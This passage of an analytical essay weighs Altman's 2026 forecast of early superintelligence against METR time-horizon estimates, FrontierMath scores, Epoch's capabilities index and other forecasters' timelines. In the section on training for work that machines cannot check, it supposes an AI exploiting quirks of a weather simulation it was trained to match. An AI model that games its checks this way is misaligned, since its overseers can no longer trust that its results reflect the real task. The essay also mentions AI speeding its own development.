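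### The estimates of February and November 2026

Three weeks before Altman's speech, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Both estimates came from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. On the earlier set of 170, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 had been 290 minutes, the figure AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% between the two sets, from 138 to 214 minutes, mainly because the tasks had changed.

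METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, the day after the keynote. The Opus result turned excitement about the chart "from feverish to panicked", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). After METR corrected an error in its analysis, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours.

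In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

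Going from 1 hour to 27 takes log₂ 27 = 4.75 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one doubling every

20 / 4.75 = 4.2 months.

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would instead have reached 47 hours. METR usually fits a trend to many models using their release dates, but this calculation uses only two estimates, which come from different task sets and are dated by publication.

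Such a splice can be misleading, as a shorter interval shows. The estimate rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, which is only 1.17 doublings in nine months, or one every 7.7 months. The change of tasks and the shaky February estimate are more likely explanations for this than a sharp slowdown in AI progress just as AI began to solve famous open problems.

Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, but METR's November figure was close to her original guess. This match doesn't fully vindicate the guess, because she was forecasting results on the old tasks.

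### Two more years at the same rate

At METR's rate, the horizon would double 24 / 3.6 = 6.7 times in another 24 months, growing from 27 hours to about 2,700, or well over a year of full-time work. But "a couple of years" from Altman's speech ends around February 2028, only 15 months after METR's report. The table extends the 27-hour estimate to both dates, assuming 40-hour working weeks.

| Doubling time | February 2028 | November 2028 |
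|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, METR's November estimate | 490 hours (12 weeks) | 2,700 hours (69 weeks) |
| 4.2 months, from the two endpoints | 320 hours (8 weeks) | 1,400 hours (35 weeks) |
| 6.4 months, METR's trend since 2019 | 140 hours (3 weeks) | 360 hours (9 weeks) |

The fastest and slowest rates differ by less than a factor of two, but after two years their results differ by almost a factor of eight.

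Any such extrapolation also assumes that longer tasks keep getting harder in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian tested this for existing tasks by replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of those lengths were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no prior reason to expect the relation to stay close to a straight line for tasks longer than those in the current set. The horizon could rise rapidly with little improvement in the models if the curve has another flat stretch, or stall despite large improvements if it has a steep one.

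Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors moved horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, the true horizons are half an hour and 13.5 hours, which are still 4.75 doublings apart. An error that affects only the longest tasks does change the doubling time. Halving just the November figure, for example, lengthens it from 4.2 to 5.3 months.

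The most serious doubt is whether the horizon applies to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on tasks that OpenAI and Google staff gave to AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own horizons. Faisal gives those horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from another index instead of using METR's measurements, and some workplace tasks may have been impossible. But he also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which is direct evidence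 against applying METR's growth rate to real work.

A trial at Epoch AI supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Some of METR's new tests also require judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation. According to Faisal, METR's staff found none of the AI designs good enough to use, though the best model had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

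### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is closer to Altman's subject. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 as research-level questions that can take experts hours or days. Tier 4, the hardest, originally had 50 more. Epoch AI has published 10 problems from the lower tiers and 2 from Tier 4, and tests models on the rest.

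These are final-answer problems, for which the model submits a short computer program that returns the answer.

When the benchmark was new, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems, according to DataLearnerAI's *FrontierMath*. Tier 4 has no score from early 2025 because Epoch AI introduced it that July.

| Date | Best Tier 4 model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.25% (3 of 48) | Manifold |
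| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% (15 of 48) | Blockchain News |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | DataLearnerAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98%, on a revised version | OpenAI |

The first score comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market that opened on launch day. Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Pro Achieves Breakthrough Performance in Mathematics on FrontierMath Tier 4* dates the 31% score to 23 January, four weeks before Altman spoke. The best score had risen fivefold in less than seven months. It then rose by only four problems in three months, before OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the new model "saturates" the test.

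The last jump is hard to interpret as a rate because Epoch AI had replaced the original Tier 4 with a second version, which may not be equally difficult. Some of the increase could come from changes to the problems, since the audit of the physics test CritPt showed how much a test's flaws can depress scores.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has privileged access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems across two runs, five of them from the withheld group. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had, so OpenAI's access gave no visible advantage. If the second version is divided in the same way, a model that solved every problem OpenAI had and no others would score 58%, compared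 with Astra's 98%.

### Epoch's combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. A model gets more credit for doing well on a test that most other models do poorly on. The index can therefore still compare the leading models after an easy benchmark stops distinguishing them, as long as harder benchmarks still do.

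Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Unlike hours of work, these points have no meaning outside the index.

The ECI shows a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding, based on evidence about Anthropic's models, that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative for its conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't fully check the assessment.

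### What happens when a test runs out

By the end of February 2026, the best models could complete almost all of METR's tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as "now nearly saturated". None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Saturation widens the uncertainty because METR needs failures to find where the success curve crosses 50%. If a model completes nearly everything, true horizons of 20 and 60 hours could produce much the same results. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and allowing eleven and a half months between the two releases, the doubling time could be

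- 4.8 months, if Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 hours;
- 3.2 months, if it was 12 hours;
- 1.9 months, if it was 66 hours.

According to METR (2026), other reasonable choices of curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them takes many hours of skilled work. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. METR's January set had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them.

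Once AI systems reach the maximum score on a test such as FrontierMath or the Olympiad, the test can no longer measure their progress. Flat scores at that point are not evidence that AI has stopped improving.

### Was the year before the speech unusually fast?

Progress on METR's measure was faster than the longer trend. The measure rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months, compared with an average of one every 6.4 months since 2019. Even the lowest value in the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a faster rate than that average, if the one-hour starting point is right.

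It is less clear that progress was faster in 2025 than in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But METR's January revision gave 89 days for the whole period since the start of 2024, which suggests that the faster trend was already under way in 2024 and that the year Altman described was probably not exceptional.

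The speed-up may also be narrower than his speech implied. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth, WeirdML, showed none, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Laboratories have focused on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the model for correct ones. Altman took most of his examples from mathematics, so they probably overstated the pace elsewhere.

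Progress on the ECI seems to have accelerated mainly after October 2025, so most of the year Altman described fell in the slower period. AI has therefore met his condition so far that systems "continue to improve at this pace", at least on tasks with checkable answers.

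## From mathematics and physics to superintelligence

Altman described how far AI had come in mathematics and physics and then forecast superintelligence, but he didn't explain how one leads to the other. Any argument that connects them is therefore a reconstruction. The simplest one that fits his speech has three premises:

1. AI will keep improving at its recent rate for about two more years.
2. Skill in mathematics and theoretical physics is a good sign of research ability in general.
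3. Systems with general research ability will soon do better research than the best scientists, or run a major company better than any executive.

Altman stated only the premise about pace, and only as a condition. The "or" in his definition helps the argument considerably. Proving theorems is very weak evidence of management skill, but AI that outperformed scientists would count as superintelligence even if it could not run a company.

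### Whether the pace will last

The usual objection to the first premise is that progress depends on computing power and skilled staff, which cannot keep growing as fast as they have. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in both to slow, and progress to slow with it. They wrote for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, and published a week before Altman's speech. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that many researchers still doubted in December that a fast takeoff was close, citing the complexity of the real world and limits on computing power and energy.

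Lifland and Kokotajlo's expectation left out any help from AI itself, which may now be substantial. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives details of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. The combined test score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025, and rose by about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's contribution alone would make progress

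1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times as fast as before.

These inputs are uncertain. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. If the 80% still held, AI's contribution would make progress 1.08 to 2.5 times as fast. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the speed-up, but the public report leaves out the specific evidence.

Companies may also slow down on purpose. webindia123's *I love people more* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and that Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about 6% of two years, so pauses like these would barely affect Altman's date. A long industry-wide pause would affect it more, but would not show that he had misjudged the technology.

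### Training on work that machines can't check

Developers train reasoning models by trial and reward, which suits mathematics because a computer can check any number of attempts. The method does not suit medicine, because testing a single drug takes so much work. Insilico Medicine's trial of rentosertib, a lung disease drug it created with generative AI, is due to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to Sanders. Management is harder still, because nobody can rerun a company's year with one decision changed.

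Terence Tao raised a version of this objection two weeks after the speech, in a public conversation with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Tao said that how much AI one can use productively is roughly proportional to how strictly one can verify its output, and that using more causes more problems than it solves. He added that a failed proof does little harm, whereas a collapsed bridge does a great deal. Even a good automatic check may become unreliable under heavy training. For example, an AI trained to match a computer simulation of the weather might eventually exploit quirks of the simulation that have nothing to do with real weather.

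Mark Chen replied that OpenAI had its models reason in ordinary language because it wanted their reasoning ability to carry over to fields such as biology, where it is less clear what counts as a breakthrough. But he said that if a model proposed the next breakthrough in machine learning, he would not know how to verify it, because often the only way to find out is to run experiments and wait.

Forecasting provides some evidence that reasoning ability carries over to other subjects. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had changed his mind a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute had announced in July that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, and in August a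 bot led the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament. Political questions are much messier than theorems, but they eventually have definite answers, so these results are not evidence that the ability carries over to work that nobody can score.

The evidence from ungraded work gives Altman's forecast less support. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, and the agents that Ansari and colleagues tried on open physics problems did not fully solve any. The premise that mathematical skill indicates general research ability is therefore probably partly true. It is most reliable for work with clear tests and less reliable when the tests are slower or vaguer.

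### Who chooses the questions

At the same event, Tao divided mathematical work into finding problems, devising strategies, choosing among them, carrying one out, verifying the result and explaining it. Most of the evidence behind Altman's claim concerns the middle steps. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) is enthusiastic about November's results but concludes that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

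One of the two objections here is that people pick problems that happen to suit AI, so the successes overstate its ability. This objection has become much weaker. In March Tao could still say that AI had not really helped with the Erdős problems that mathematicians had worked on hardest. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came in May, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, points out that people had for decades named this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. It is therefore implausible that Alpöge chose it because it was easy.

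The other objection, which First Proof's organisers share, is that finding a good question is a large part of research. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, but they were all existing questions.

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) assumes that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level tasks, and asks what mathematicians want from research. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, but has to keep adding to it. Someone must also verify the solutions, explain them clearly, get other mathematicians to accept and use them, and finally work them into the textbooks. He considers the last stage the most valuable and the least suited to AI. He also considers building theories at least as important as solving problems.

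By Tao's standard, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it, so the Riemann proof would currently fail. Arguably, this standard describes what people need from mathematics, and an AI could use a theorem that nobody understood. But Tao also notes that AI owes its success in mathematics to theories that people spent centuries rebuilding into a usable form. Nobody knows whether new theories need the same treatment before AI can build on them. If they do, many unexplained proofs might eventually slow AI down too.

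### Experiments and know-how

On 22 November, two days after the Riemann announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, reports Wang's view that intelligence was no longer the obstacle, and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* (2026) explains that he meant the obstacles to outperforming the best humans everywhere. He presumably used "plumbing" to mean connecting models to the data, software and equipment they need.

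Wang may well be right about what remains, but his list doesn't mean that superintelligence is close, because experiments are often the slowest part of science. Suppose a project takes four months of thinking and eight months of experiments. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project from twelve months to eight, which is only 1.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, the AI would have to reduce the number of experiments. If it chose them so well that half were enough, the project would take four months, which is three times as fast.

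Slow experiments are a stronger objection to Altman's promises about medicine than to his definition of superintelligence. Even the best scientists have to wait for experiments, so a system could do better research than them and still take years to find cures. But the delay would also make it harder to train such a system and to show that it was better. Altman seems to accept part of this. According to Sanders, he said in December that he expected biology and medicine to make big progress next, but admitted that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data is limited.

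Know-how is probably the main obstacle to the other half of his definition. Much of what an executive knows about staff, customers and rivals isn't written down, so a model can't learn it from text. None of the results in mathematics or physics bears on whether AI could acquire it.

### AI that does AI research

Another argument avoids some of these problems because it requires AI to be good only at AI research at first, not at biology or management. That AI could then help build successors that are better at everything else. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Mark Chen said in March that OpenAI's core goal was to use AI to develop stronger AI. He also said that a badly designed experiment in AI research wastes a lot of money and computing power, so this route has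 its own bottleneck.

OpenAI has set dates for this plan. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) lists an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The second date is 25 months after Altman's speech, close to "a couple of years", so his superintelligence forecast may in effect have been OpenAI's research schedule.

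OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. The definition may also have become easier to meet, because the intern was originally meant to tackle such tasks independently, according to a summary of Will Douglas Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, based on an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

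OpenAI's evidence was mostly about how much its staff used AI. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. The Rundown AI explains that OpenAI added up the agents' running time and divided it into eight-hour days, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours of running time, or one agent working day and night for each person. The figure doesn't measure how much useful research the agents produced.

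Later figures are more informative. *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up that OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the frontier as "jagged" in its subtitle. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Results can evidently vary widely even within one company's technical work, much of which a computer can test.

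OpenAI therefore met its target under its September definition, which allows for human direction. But it had not built an intern that could reliably work alone for several days, since its agents still failed more than half of much shorter tasks. The results also suggest that real research is harder for AI than METR's tests, where the best public models succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours.

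More AI output doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people had to review it all. Tao expects the same in mathematics, with proofs piling up faster than anyone can check or absorb them. A company could avoid this bottleneck only by trusting AI to review its own work, which would bring back the problem of verification in a field where mistakes are expensive.

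### Altman's forecasts before and after the speech

In September 2025 Altman said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that could do things people cannot. Fortune considered him slightly less optimistic than his rivals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to beat people at almost everything by 2027, and Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than the smartest human by 2026.

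AI may already have met the standard for superintelligence that Altman set in September 2025, a scientific discovery "that humans cannot make on their own". Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis 14 months after his remark, after mathematicians had failed to do so for 167 years. That failure doesn't prove that humans could not have found a proof on their own, though. Mowshowitz notes that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a separate 940-page manuscript on the problem, which by his own account has errors and is far from ready. If one accepts the Riemann proof as such a discovery, AI met Altman's 2025 standard earlier than he forecast. Whether it has met the standard he set in New Delhi is still an open question.

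Altman has a commercial interest in such forecasts, since OpenAI needs investors to pay for its data centres. That is a good reason not to take his word for what unreleased models can do, but it doesn't make a forecast false. Past forecasts are more useful evidence, though assessments of them conflict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and marked only one as correct. Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 was among the misses. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

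Todd's comparison deserves more weight, because five predictions are very few and the Ledger deliberately picks the loudest. His rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. If that ratio held for Altman's "couple of years", early superintelligence would arrive between early 2028 and early 2032. Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts, so this range is only a rough guide.

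In December 2026, Altman became both more confident and more worried about AI. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he predicted at an Amazon conference on 1 December that the acceleration would continue through 2027. On a podcast released five days later, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. He gave no date for the singularity and said he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. In February, he had given the end of 2028 as the date for his forecast about data centres.

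Altman now also wants to cap how much smarter than people AI may become, and to raise the cap as safety methods improve. He proposed this in an article with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One measure they proposed is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and lower is better. On the podcast, Altman said he was not very confident that letting AI improve itself without restriction would go well. If governments or companies adopted such limits, AI might improve more slowly than his February forecast assumed.

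### What other forecasters expect

Forecasters outside the AI companies now give dates at least as early as Altman's. The milestones in the table differ, and several are stricter than his.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would prefer AI alone to the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
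| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | Perhaps early 2028 |
| OpenAI's target | Fully autonomous AI researcher | March 2028 |

The revision by Sentinel, a forecasting group, appears in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures Project's dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

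The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times this year. In February it found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed. The large revision came less than three months later, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic.

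Lifland and colleagues estimated from that study that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. They responded mostly by looking for faults in their model. But a result so unlikely under the model is also reason to doubt the estimate, which relies on a guess and on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

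Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which put the first milestone in the table between about July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement offers limited reassurance because some of the methods use Anthropic's own data on automation or people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. They acknowledge that such estimates may be too high. They have no product to sell, but they want the industry to pause or slow down, and an early date makes that more urgent.

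People both inside and outside OpenAI have expressed more cautious views. According to the summary of Heaven's article, Pachocki did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028, but thought AI could transform the world without that. This is compatible with Altman's forecast, since a system could outperform the best scientists at research and still be worse than most people at other things. Wang announced that superintelligence was arriving, but rejected the idea that it was inevitable. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as calling that belief "lazy thinking".
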